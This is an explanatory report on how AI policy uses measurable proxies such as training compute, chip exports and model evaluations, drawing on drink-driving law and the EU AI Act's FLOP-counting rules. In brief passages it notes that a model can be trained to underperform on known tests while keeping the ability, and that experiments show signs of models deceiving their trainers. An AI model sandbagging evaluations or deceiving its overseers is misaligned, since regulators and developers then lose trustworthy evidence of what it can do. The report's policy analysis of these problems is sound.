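# How compute monitoring, model evaluations and other technical mechanisms are built into AI policy

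## What technical mechanisms do inside a rule

A technical mechanism in AI policy is a tool or method that a rule can rely on to measure, limit or mark something about an AI system or the hardware it runs on. Examples include counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, testing what the finished model can do, and tracking where the most powerful chips go. Legislators use such mechanisms because nobody can directly measure the things they worry about, such as the chance that a model will help somebody make a weapon. They instead write the rule around a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that they expect to rise and fall with the danger. A threshold is the value of that quantity above which the law treats a model, a company or a shipment differently, often by imposing a legal duty.

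Lawmakers were building technical mechanisms into rules long before AI. The legal alcohol limit for drivers has all the same parts, and its weaknesses have become clear over nearly sixty years of use in Britain.

### The drink-driving limit

Britain punished drunk drivers well before it had an alcohol limit. Until 1967, prosecutors had to prove drunkenness, or loss of proper control, from signs such as slurred speech, unsteadiness and the smell of alcohol (*When Did Drink Driving Become Illegal In The UK?*, by the law firm JMW). The offence was hard to enforce. It also missed much of the problem, because many drivers whose drinking makes them dangerous are far from drunk (*Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, by the transport researcher Richard Allsop, 2020).

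Drink-driving law was meant to reduce deaths and injuries on the road. A police officer cannot apply that objective to a single driver at a single moment, so the law needed something to measure in the driver. The case for blood alcohol came from Grand Rapids, Michigan, where researchers in 1962–63 compared drivers who had been in collisions with drivers who had not. The risk of a collision nearly doubled by 0.8 to 1.0 grams of alcohol per litre of blood and climbed steeply after that. Parliament set the British threshold in 1967 at 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood (0.8 grams per litre). The *Road Traffic Act 1988* keeps that figure and adds equivalents for urine and breath (35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath).

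Later and larger datasets put the risk of a fatal collision at about double the sober level at 0.3 grams of alcohol per litre of blood, five times at 0.5 and ten times at 0.8. Nothing special happens in the body at 0.8, which is the same as 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres. According to Allsop, many countries first chose limits that would mainly affect a minority of heavy drinkers. He advises governments to lower a limit only with public support, and thinks anything under 0.2 grams per litre is hard to enforce in practice. The legal limit is therefore a compromise between the evidence on risk, what the public will accept and what the police can check.

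The main duty is not to drive, try to drive or be in charge of a vehicle while over the alcohol limit. The prosecution does not have to show that the alcohol affected the driving. A driver who refuses without reasonable excuse to give a specimen also commits an offence, because otherwise anyone could evade the limit by refusing the test.

*Road Traffic*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes two stages of checking. A roadside device first indicates only whether the driver is likely to be over the limit. The driver then takes an evidential test, usually at a police station, by giving two specimens of breath, and only the lower reading counts. The limit is 35 micrograms, but prosecutors allow for error by not charging a driver who reads below 40. A convicted driver faces up to six months in prison, an unlimited fine and a ban of at least a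 year, according to the government's page *Drink-driving penalties*.

That margin existed partly to avoid constant disputes about the test's accuracy in marginal cases, the Law Society of Scotland reported in *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in* (2014). When Scotland lowered its breath limit to 22 micrograms that year, its chief prosecutor also restricted the old margin, so the rule became stricter than the change in the statute alone would show.

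The proxy also misses some of the harm. Allsop estimated that in England and Wales, for every four deaths in collisions where somebody exceeded the limit, there was one more in a collision involving a driver who had been drinking but stayed under it. The law partly covers such cases through the separate offence of driving while unfit through drink or drugs, which does not depend on any particular reading.

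The 1988 Act lets a minister change the alcohol limit by regulations, without a new Act of Parliament, but this does not guarantee that the limit will be revised. Scotland changed its limit that way. England and Wales still have the limit from 1967, and the government announced only in January 2026, in *Thousands of lives to be saved under bold new Road Safety Strategy*, that it would consult on lowering it. According to *CDC Grand Rounds*, limits in American states fell further as evidence on fatal crashes accumulated, from Indiana's 0.15 per cent in 1939 to 0.10 in the 1960s and Utah's 0.08 in 1980.

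Drink-drive deaths in Britain fell from 1,640 in 1979 to 200 in 2015, according to the Department for Transport's *Life-saving drink drive law turns 50* (2017). We can't work out from these figures how much of the fall was due to the limit, because the series starts twelve years after the limit was introduced and publicity campaigns ran throughout. *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* reports an American analysis of crashes from 1982 to 2005 that tried to separate the causes. The analysis attributed 44 per cent of the reduction in fatal crashes to five alcohol safety laws combined.

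Drafters of any rule that rests on a measurement have to state the objective, choose the measure, set the threshold, write the duty, check compliance and revise the rule. In practice they move back and forth between these steps. If nobody can check a threshold, they have to reconsider the measure. If the measuring instrument is disputed, prosecutors may have to change how they apply the duty.

### Four roles for a measurement

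A measurement can play quite different parts in a rule, and much confusion in AI policy comes from mistaking one for another.

A technical mechanism can determine **who a rule covers**. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. Providers may exceed this threshold, but they take on extra duties if they do. In drink-driving law, the threshold is most similar to the roadside test, which identifies drivers for a fuller examination.

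A technical mechanism can be **the duty itself**, when the law requires someone to measure something and report the result, whatever it is. A driver's obligation to give a specimen is of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the most compute-intensive models to share with the federal government the results of all their red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

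A technical mechanism can serve as **evidence of compliance** with a duty that the law expresses in other terms. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so a provider will have to use test results to show that its system is accurate enough. Similarly, when someone is charged with driving while unfit through drugs, a urine sample shows that a drug was present, but evidence of the driver's condition has to show that they were unfit to drive.

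Finally, it can set **a limit that may not be exceeded**, such as the 80 milligrams or the performance level above which US export rules bar sending a chip to China without a licence.

How much error a rule can tolerate depends on how it uses the measurement. A rough measurement may be good enough to decide who gets a closer look, because the closer look can correct it. When the measurement alone decides whether someone has committed an offence, an error can convict an innocent person or clear a guilty one. This is why British law uses the lower of two breath-alcohol readings at the police station but makes no such allowance in roadside screening.

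### Compute, chips and evaluations

A language model contains billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Each addition or multiplication during training is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of these operations is the training compute.

An analyst can estimate that total from the hardware or from the model. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the running time. Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

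10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For the other estimate, engineers commonly reckon six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text comes to the same figure:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Rules about models usually concern a total of this sort, while rules about chips concern a speed, in operations per *second*. The two are easy to mix up because their abbreviations look alike. Running a finished model also takes operations, called inference compute, but these do not count towards the training total.

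AI chips are processors that carry out very many of these operations in parallel. Besides speed, Reuel and colleagues list memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can fetch data) and interconnect bandwidth (how fast it can exchange data with other chips) as properties that matter, but they treat how each affects a chip's suitability for AI work as an unsettled question. Developers link thousands of chips into clusters inside data centres, which they own or rent from a cloud company. The cloud company typically already collects high-level data about its customers and their workloads. It is less clear whether it could use that data to reliably tell a large training run from other work, especially if a customer tries to hide the run by splitting it across several accounts or providers.

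A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The test might be a set of virology questions or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. The score depends on the model, but also on the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability. Two competent teams can therefore get different results from the same model, whereas an approved breath-testing device should give much the same reading whichever officer holds it. Reuel and colleagues judged in 2024 that assessing general-purpose models was still closer to an art than a science.

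On its way to the public a model passes through several stages, each with its own things to measure.

| Stage | What happens | What someone can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The developer gathers data and obtains chips | Number, speed and location of chips; contents of the dataset |
| Main training | The model learns from the bulk of its data | Training compute; activity in the data centre |
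| Fine-tuning | Further training on smaller, chosen data shapes its behaviour | Additional compute; changes in behaviour |
| Testing | The developer or outsiders evaluate the model | Scores on dangerous or useful tasks; resistance to misuse |
| Release and use | Customers reach the model through an online service or download it | Inference compute; patterns of use; incidents |

Measurements from the top of the table come early enough for a government to act on, but they are weak indicators of harm. Evaluations come closer to measuring harm but have to wait until there is a model to test, and incident reports have to wait until an incident has happened. Fine-tuning and better tools can also make a model more capable after it has been measured and released, while adding little to its training compute. A modern system often comes out of several rounds of data preparation and training, and Reuel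 and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the compute for the auxiliary rounds should count toward the total.

### Technical AI governance

Reuel and colleagues, a group of more than thirty researchers, introduced technical AI governance as a field for problems of this kind. They defined it as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. They searched two academic databases for literature with that focus and found no matching titles or abstracts. They think the field can help identify where government needs to step in, help officials compare their options, and provide the means to enforce a rule or comply with it.

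Their catalogue sorts the work by what it acts on (data, compute, models and algorithms, or deployment) and by six capacities that governance needs. The six include *assessment*, which evaluates systems and their effects. *Access* lets outsiders examine models and data without unacceptable harm to privacy. *Verification* checks developers' claims, for instance about where their chips are or what they trained. *Security* protects models and hardware from theft and tampering. *Ecosystem monitoring* tracks how the industry and its risks are changing.

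The remaining capacity, *operationalization*, is the translation of ethical principles, legal requirements and policy aims into concrete technical procedures and standards, such as getting from "fewer deaths" to "35 micrograms". Reuel and colleagues show how it can go wrong with the example of a government that tries to protect consumers by requiring a safety evaluation before any model goes on sale. If the available evaluations are not robust, the requirement may fail to keep unsafe products off the market and also lead people to believe that those products are safe. Reuel and colleagues also describe many of the tools in the catalogue as hypothetical, and warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values.

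Only three of the catalogue's 101 sample research questions fall under operationalization, and one of those is which properties of an AI system, if any, most reliably indicate risk. The legislators who wrote the first AI thresholds had no evidence comparable to the Grand Rapids findings, which Parliament had three years before it set a legal alcohol limit for drivers.

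## Choosing what to measure for a given policy objective

"Safe AI" is too vague an aim to enforce. To write a rule that serves it, a drafter has to decide whose conduct the rule governs, which harm it should reduce, when somebody has to act, and which official decision the measurement will inform.

Suppose a legislature wants developers to warn a government agency about any model that could substantially help make a biological weapon. The warning has to arrive before release, and the agency will use it to decide whether to run its own tests on the model. Counts of users and incidents won't work because they exist only after release. A fairly crude measure will do, because the agency is only deciding whether to look more closely. If the rule governed cloud companies instead of developers, the measure would have to be something a cloud company can see, such as the chip-hours it has sold.

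In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) set out similar questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. The answers depend on one another. They argue that a crude metric should be paired with light, provisional requirements, and that a stricter requirement generally calls for a higher threshold, so that it applies to fewer developers.

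### What makes a good proxy

Breath alcohol does well by almost any standard, but measures of AI systems tend to do well in some respects and badly in others.

A measure is often linked to harm only through several steps. For example, more training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks.

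California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this problem in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have regulated models above 10²⁶ operations. He asked whether rules should follow the cost and number of computations or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* reported. The same month he asked a group of academics for advice. Their answer came from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which sorts thresholds by what they describe:

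- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, in money or compute;
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software flaws;
- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users.

Regulators in other fields also use numerical thresholds. American workplace rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, and product-safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. The EU puts stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

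Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the kind of threshold that matches the rule's purpose. A legislature can exempt companies by headcount or revenue to protect start-ups, look at test results to prevent misuse, or look at how widely people use a model to guard against large-scale disruption. Drafters should then check that the measure works in practice, which depends on when the quantity becomes available, how easily people can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it.

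Timing matters because developers cannot act on a duty before they know it applies to them. A rule on handling training data, for example, makes little sense if a company learns only after release that it has crossed the threshold. Verification matters because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that they are exempt. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that left this judgement to the companies and resulted in widespread "null compliance".

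A drafter also has to consider what a company would do to stay under the threshold. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect. Cutting training compute is less attractive, because with the same methods it produces a weaker model. But Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* pointed out that developers look for ways to use less compute anyway, because they have to pay for it. A compute threshold can therefore become a poor measure of capability even if nobody tries to evade it.

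Every threshold covers some harmless actors and misses some dangerous ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers reversed its goal to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents, in under six hours. Specialised scientific models like this can need very little compute, so a threshold high enough to spare ordinary language models would miss them.

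### The candidates compared

**Training compute** is the earliest measure available. Developers plan it before a large run because they have to budget for the chips, and cloud companies can check the figure against the chip-hours they bill without seeing the model or its data. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming cheap rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. But training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler and the California group both conclude that it should serve only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

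**Inference compute** matters more now because many models give better answers when they spend longer on a question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with inference compute. Neither the EU threshold nor the one in Biden's executive order accounted for this. But inference compute varies with each question and with how much the customer is willing to pay, and developers rarely publish it. Monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

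**Measured capability** is much more closely tied to the harm. It also reflects gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which Heim and Koessler say can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. But testing comes late and is slow and expensive, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Some would still prefer to define the most advanced models by their capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write such a definition and keep it up to date.

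**Revenue and research spending** come from a company's accounts, which officials and auditors already know how to read. They can be used to judge whether a company can afford to comply, but not to assess any particular model.

**The number of users** is a good measure for harms that grow with use, such as biased answers or a failure that interrupts thousands of businesses at once. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists factors for identifying models with systemic risk, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Users can be counted only after a model is released, which is too late to prevent a harmful release, and the count would leave out anyone who stole a copy. The developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how many people use it.

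**Hardware held** has the advantage of being physical, since somebody has to make, ship and house the chips. Biden's order required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed as well as on models. But the same cluster can train a new model or serve customers of an old one, so owning it is evidence of what a company could do but doesn't show how the company is using it.

**Field of use** suits harms that come from a particular decision, such as a biased refusal of a job or a loan. *Why context not compute is the key to AI governance*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that where the training data came from and how well it fits the intended use are the most reliable signs of whether a system suits its purpose. Heim and Koessler agree that rules against discrimination should generally depend on the application, not on compute. But a general-purpose model has no single field to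 assess before release, and the boundaries of a field can be hard to draw. HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, covered AI systems affecting access to employment. On a plausible reading, it would have required a small business to write an impact assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees it.

No single measure is best on every criterion. A common solution is to use a measure that is easy to apply to find the models worth examining, and a better one to decide what to do about them. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full risk assessment.

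### Regulating models or companies

A drafter who wants a rule to cover the most advanced AI development can base its trigger on the model or on the company that builds it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for basing it on the company.

They argue that models change too fast to be a good target for regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly below SB 1047's compute threshold. It is also unclear when a model counts as new. Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and add tools to them, so a duty to report on each "new model" either applies to trivial changes or misses important ones. A duty on the company doesn't require deciding which models are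 new, because the company can report at regular intervals on whatever it has found in any of its systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list dangers that no property of a model would reveal. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems. It might also run dozens of small models that are each below the threshold but dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can concentrate on the product, because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it has left the factory.

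Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think a government would need to revise such a figure less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

The case for a model-based trigger is that the model is closer to the danger than the company's spending is. The size of a training run gives at least a rough indication of whether a company's next release will be able to help an attacker, which its total spending does not. Cloud companies can help verify the size of the run. An official checking a spending trigger would have to decide which salaries and computers count as research into broadly capable AI, and under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, that depends partly on what the developer was aiming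 to build.

Bommasani and colleagues are wary of ordinary company-size thresholds for another reason. These thresholds could miss important developers, since DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. They could also cover a large manufacturer that was only trying out AI. The $1 billion trigger mostly avoids covering such manufacturers because it counts only spending on AI research, but it can still miss a company that spends less and produces something dangerous.

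Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the biggest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer for the smaller ones. They still think such rules would be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. They are more confident about dealing with evasion. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. With so few leading developers, this would also be easy to spot.

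o1 is a harder case for supporters of model-based triggers. Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually took around 1 per cent as much compute. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates that later training took 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Heim and Koessler advise combining compute with other measures in this situation, such as test results or numbers of users.

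A law can combine the two approaches by using a model to identify a company and then regulating the company as a whole, for example by covering every developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step. American state laws now define frontier developers by training compute and add a revenue test for large frontier developers. Anthropic (2026), which would itself be subject to the rules, proposed covering developers that train models above 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Requiring both the compute test and the financial test would exempt rich companies that have only small models, but it would also exempt a poorly funded company with a single powerful model.

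The choice of trigger should depend on the duty. Staff vetting, computer security and whistleblower protection concern the whole company, so a trigger based on the company suits them well. A duty to test before release still requires a way to identify what to test. A company-based trigger also requires a definition of which companies it covers. For example, according to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body with legally binding rules. The proposal would bind all frontier developers, so someone would have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

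### Four objectives, four measures

The best measure for one objective can be nearly useless for another, as these four examples show.

| Objective | Best measure | Runner-up | What the best measure cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the release of a dangerous model | Planned training compute | The developer's spending on AI research | Whether the model really is dangerous, or whether a smaller one is |
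| Keeping computing power from a rival state | Performance and number of chips shipped | Computing time sold to foreign cloud customers | Who ends up using the chips, and for what |
| Limiting help with a cyber or biological attack | Test results on tasks that an attacker would need to do | Training compute, with a lower threshold for biological models | That the model lacks an ability the testers failed to find |
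| Letting people recognise synthetic media | Whether software can detect the AI generator's mark in the file | A signed record of where the file came from | Whether an unmarked file is genuine |

Training compute is the best measure for early warning, mainly because it is available in time. Research spending is also available early, but it identifies only the company, so officials would still have to find the model.

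Chips are an unusually direct measure for the second objective because computing power is what the government wants to withhold. The main gap is remote access, because a customer in the rival state can rent chips in another country without any hardware crossing the border. Export controls on hardware therefore need to be paired with some check on cloud customers.

The third objective concerns what a particular model can do, so it is worth testing the model directly. Compute is a poor substitute for such a test, especially in biology. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure that such a threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so a great many laboratories could cross a low threshold, and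 data quality matters much more to what these tools can do.

The harm from synthetic media comes from the individual picture, recording or video. A tiny company can make a convincing fake with a cheap model, so the model's size and the developer's wealth are largely irrelevant. The rule has to apply to the output, usually by requiring a mark that software can detect.

### When there is no usable measure

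For some objectives, none of these measures is good enough. For example, researchers have seen signs in experiments that models tend to deceive the people who train them, but disagree about whether models would behave the same way in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding such a tendency brought a developer under the law, developers would have a reason not to look for it. Other objectives depend on a quantity that exists but that nobody can collect data on, such as the number of people running a model that anyone can download and copy.

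A drafter can require developers to disclose which dangers they looked for and what they found. Because the findings would not determine whether the law applied to them, developers would have much less reason to avoid looking. After a model is released, governments can collect reports of incidents, as they do for aircraft and vaccines. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms, which developers must report and users may report voluntarily. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it. Reports are also expensive to process. The American government estimates that running its mandatory cyber-incident reporting scheme will cost billions of dollars over ten years.

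**Liability** allows a court to examine what happened instead of relying on a figure chosen in advance. SB 1047 would have combined the two approaches by using compute to identify the models it covered and then requiring their developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Heim and Koessler say that liability in general should not depend on a compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says a court could still treat compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen the harm. The prospect of being sued may make developers more careful, but a court rules only after the damage is done, which is little help if the damage is catastrophic or permanent.

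The remaining option is **case-by-case review**. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such models. This lets officials respond to dangers the drafters did not foresee, but it makes the law harder for developers to predict. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an American advocacy group that wants federal legislation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of advanced models on unspecified criteria. The EU limits this problem by publishing the factors the Commission must consider, so developers at least know what evidence to prepare.

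## Setting a training-compute threshold

To find out whether its model exceeds a compute threshold, a developer has to estimate how many operations the training took. It can work from the model or from the hardware, and both methods gave 3 × 10²⁵ with the round numbers used earlier. The estimate is less straightforward for real training runs, and lawmakers also have to decide which operations to count.

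### Counting the same model twice

Meta published unusually full details of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that it released in July 2024. According to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The count from the model is therefore:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.

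For the hardware count, Meta's model card (a fact sheet that comes with the model) gives 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. Each H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second in the number format Meta mainly used, and Meta reported that its chips reached 38 to 43 per cent of that. At 40 per cent:

(3.084 × 10⁷ × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second figure is about 16 per cent higher than the first, partly because the formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate each token to the others in a passage. Chip-hours can also include lost time. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of training, although it kept the chips doing useful work for more than 90 per cent of the period. If a tenth of the chip-hours were lost, the hardware count falls to about 4.0 × 10²⁵.

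The utilisation figure matters most. Meta measured it, but outsiders usually have to guess. At 50 per cent utilisation, the same chip-hours would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 1.5 times the count from the model.

On any of these figures, Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is well above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ that American laws use. The Austrian regulator RTR also puts it at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

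The formula can be much further off for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which many developers now build. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ with the active parameters, a third of the EU threshold, and 6 × 10²⁵ with all the parameters, six times the threshold. The active count is the correct one to use because the other parameters are not used in the computation for that token.

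The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore recommend the six-times formula only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters every time. Developers may choose any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and are expected to document their assumptions. The two Llama counts agree to within that margin. But a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵, so a model close to the threshold may be reported on either side of it.

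### What belongs in the total

Even an exact measurement of training compute depends on how training is defined. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard, and that published estimates usually cover only the final run of main training. The EU AI Act is broader, referring to the cumulative compute from all activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission generally includes whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

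| Compute spent on | Does it count in the EU? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, and later training by the same developer | Yes | It directly changes the model's parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer throws away | The developer needed all the samples to pick the best ones |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Developers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
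| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes | Their training becomes part of the result |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | Only the researchers' knowledge carries over |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | The Commission gives no specific reason |

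The last and most generous exception leaves out the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often by using the larger model's answers as training text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which were written by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10²³, which counts if the text stays private. The total is 1.5 × 10²⁴, far below the EU threshold, because it excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta used to train the larger model.

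A distilled model is usually weaker than its parent, and counting all of the parent's training compute toward every small distilled model would put many harmless models over the threshold. But distillation passes on some of the parent's capabilities, so the small model's own compute total understates what it can do. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with this separately, by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

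How to count a main run that fails halfway is less clear. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used before the failure should count, because it shaped the finished model. If the developer starts again from nothing, the abandoned run probably doesn't count under the Commission's general rule, even though the developer paid for it and a cloud company's bills would include both runs.

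When several organisations build a model together, one of them also has to be responsible for the total training compute. If one company commissions a model from another and markets it under its own name, the Commission treats the first company as the provider, the party with the legal duties. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

### How the European scheme works

The EU AI Act places general duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and extra duties on those whose models carry systemic risk. Compute helps determine which models fall into each category, though its legal status differs between the two.

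The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, but sets no compute threshold for this definition. The Commission's guidelines add an indicative criterion, which a model meets if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because it is typical for models with about a billion parameters, a size the Act's introductory text mentions. It tested the figure on eight unnamed models, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, used the least compute and fell below the threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters but exceeded the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

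The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It raised the figure tenfold after deciding that the smaller models it had looked at were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profits had built them purely for research.

A model trained with more than 10²³ operations is not necessarily general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model trained to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ operations. It generates text and is above the threshold, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose.

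Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models as carrying systemic risk if they have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act itself sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, above which a model is presumed to have these capabilities. The provider can try to rebut that presumption.

The Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises as the most advanced models improve. But the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until the Commission formally changes it. As the leading models improve, a model just over the threshold becomes less likely to be among them, so the presumption becomes less accurate for such models. The Commission partly allows for this by considering how far a model exceeds the threshold when a provider contests the model's status.

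Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the model's total training compute before training starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, they should notify then, through the Commission's secure document system. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking compute, because later training by the same company adds to the model's total, even after release.

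The provider can contest the result by submitting arguments with its notification. It must show that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, normally because the model is less capable than the leading ones. Evidence can include test scores, or forecasts of scores if the model isn't finished. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. It considers that a model with good safeguards still carries the risk, and that the provider should present the safeguards as part of managing it.

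The burden of proof is on the provider, and the extra duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. A provider that fails to notify the Commission can be fined, and the Commission can designate its model anyway.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can normally skip some of the documentation, but not if the model is classified as carrying systemic risk. For a model that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 405B, the compute count therefore affects the basic duties as well as the additional ones. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to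 comply.

### When someone else modifies the model

Thousands of companies adapt other companies' models. The Commission treats such a company as a provider in its own right only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that continued the training would need around 5.2 trillion more tokens to reach that, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. If the company doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if not. A company that exceeds the one-third mark when modifying a systemic-risk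 model must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

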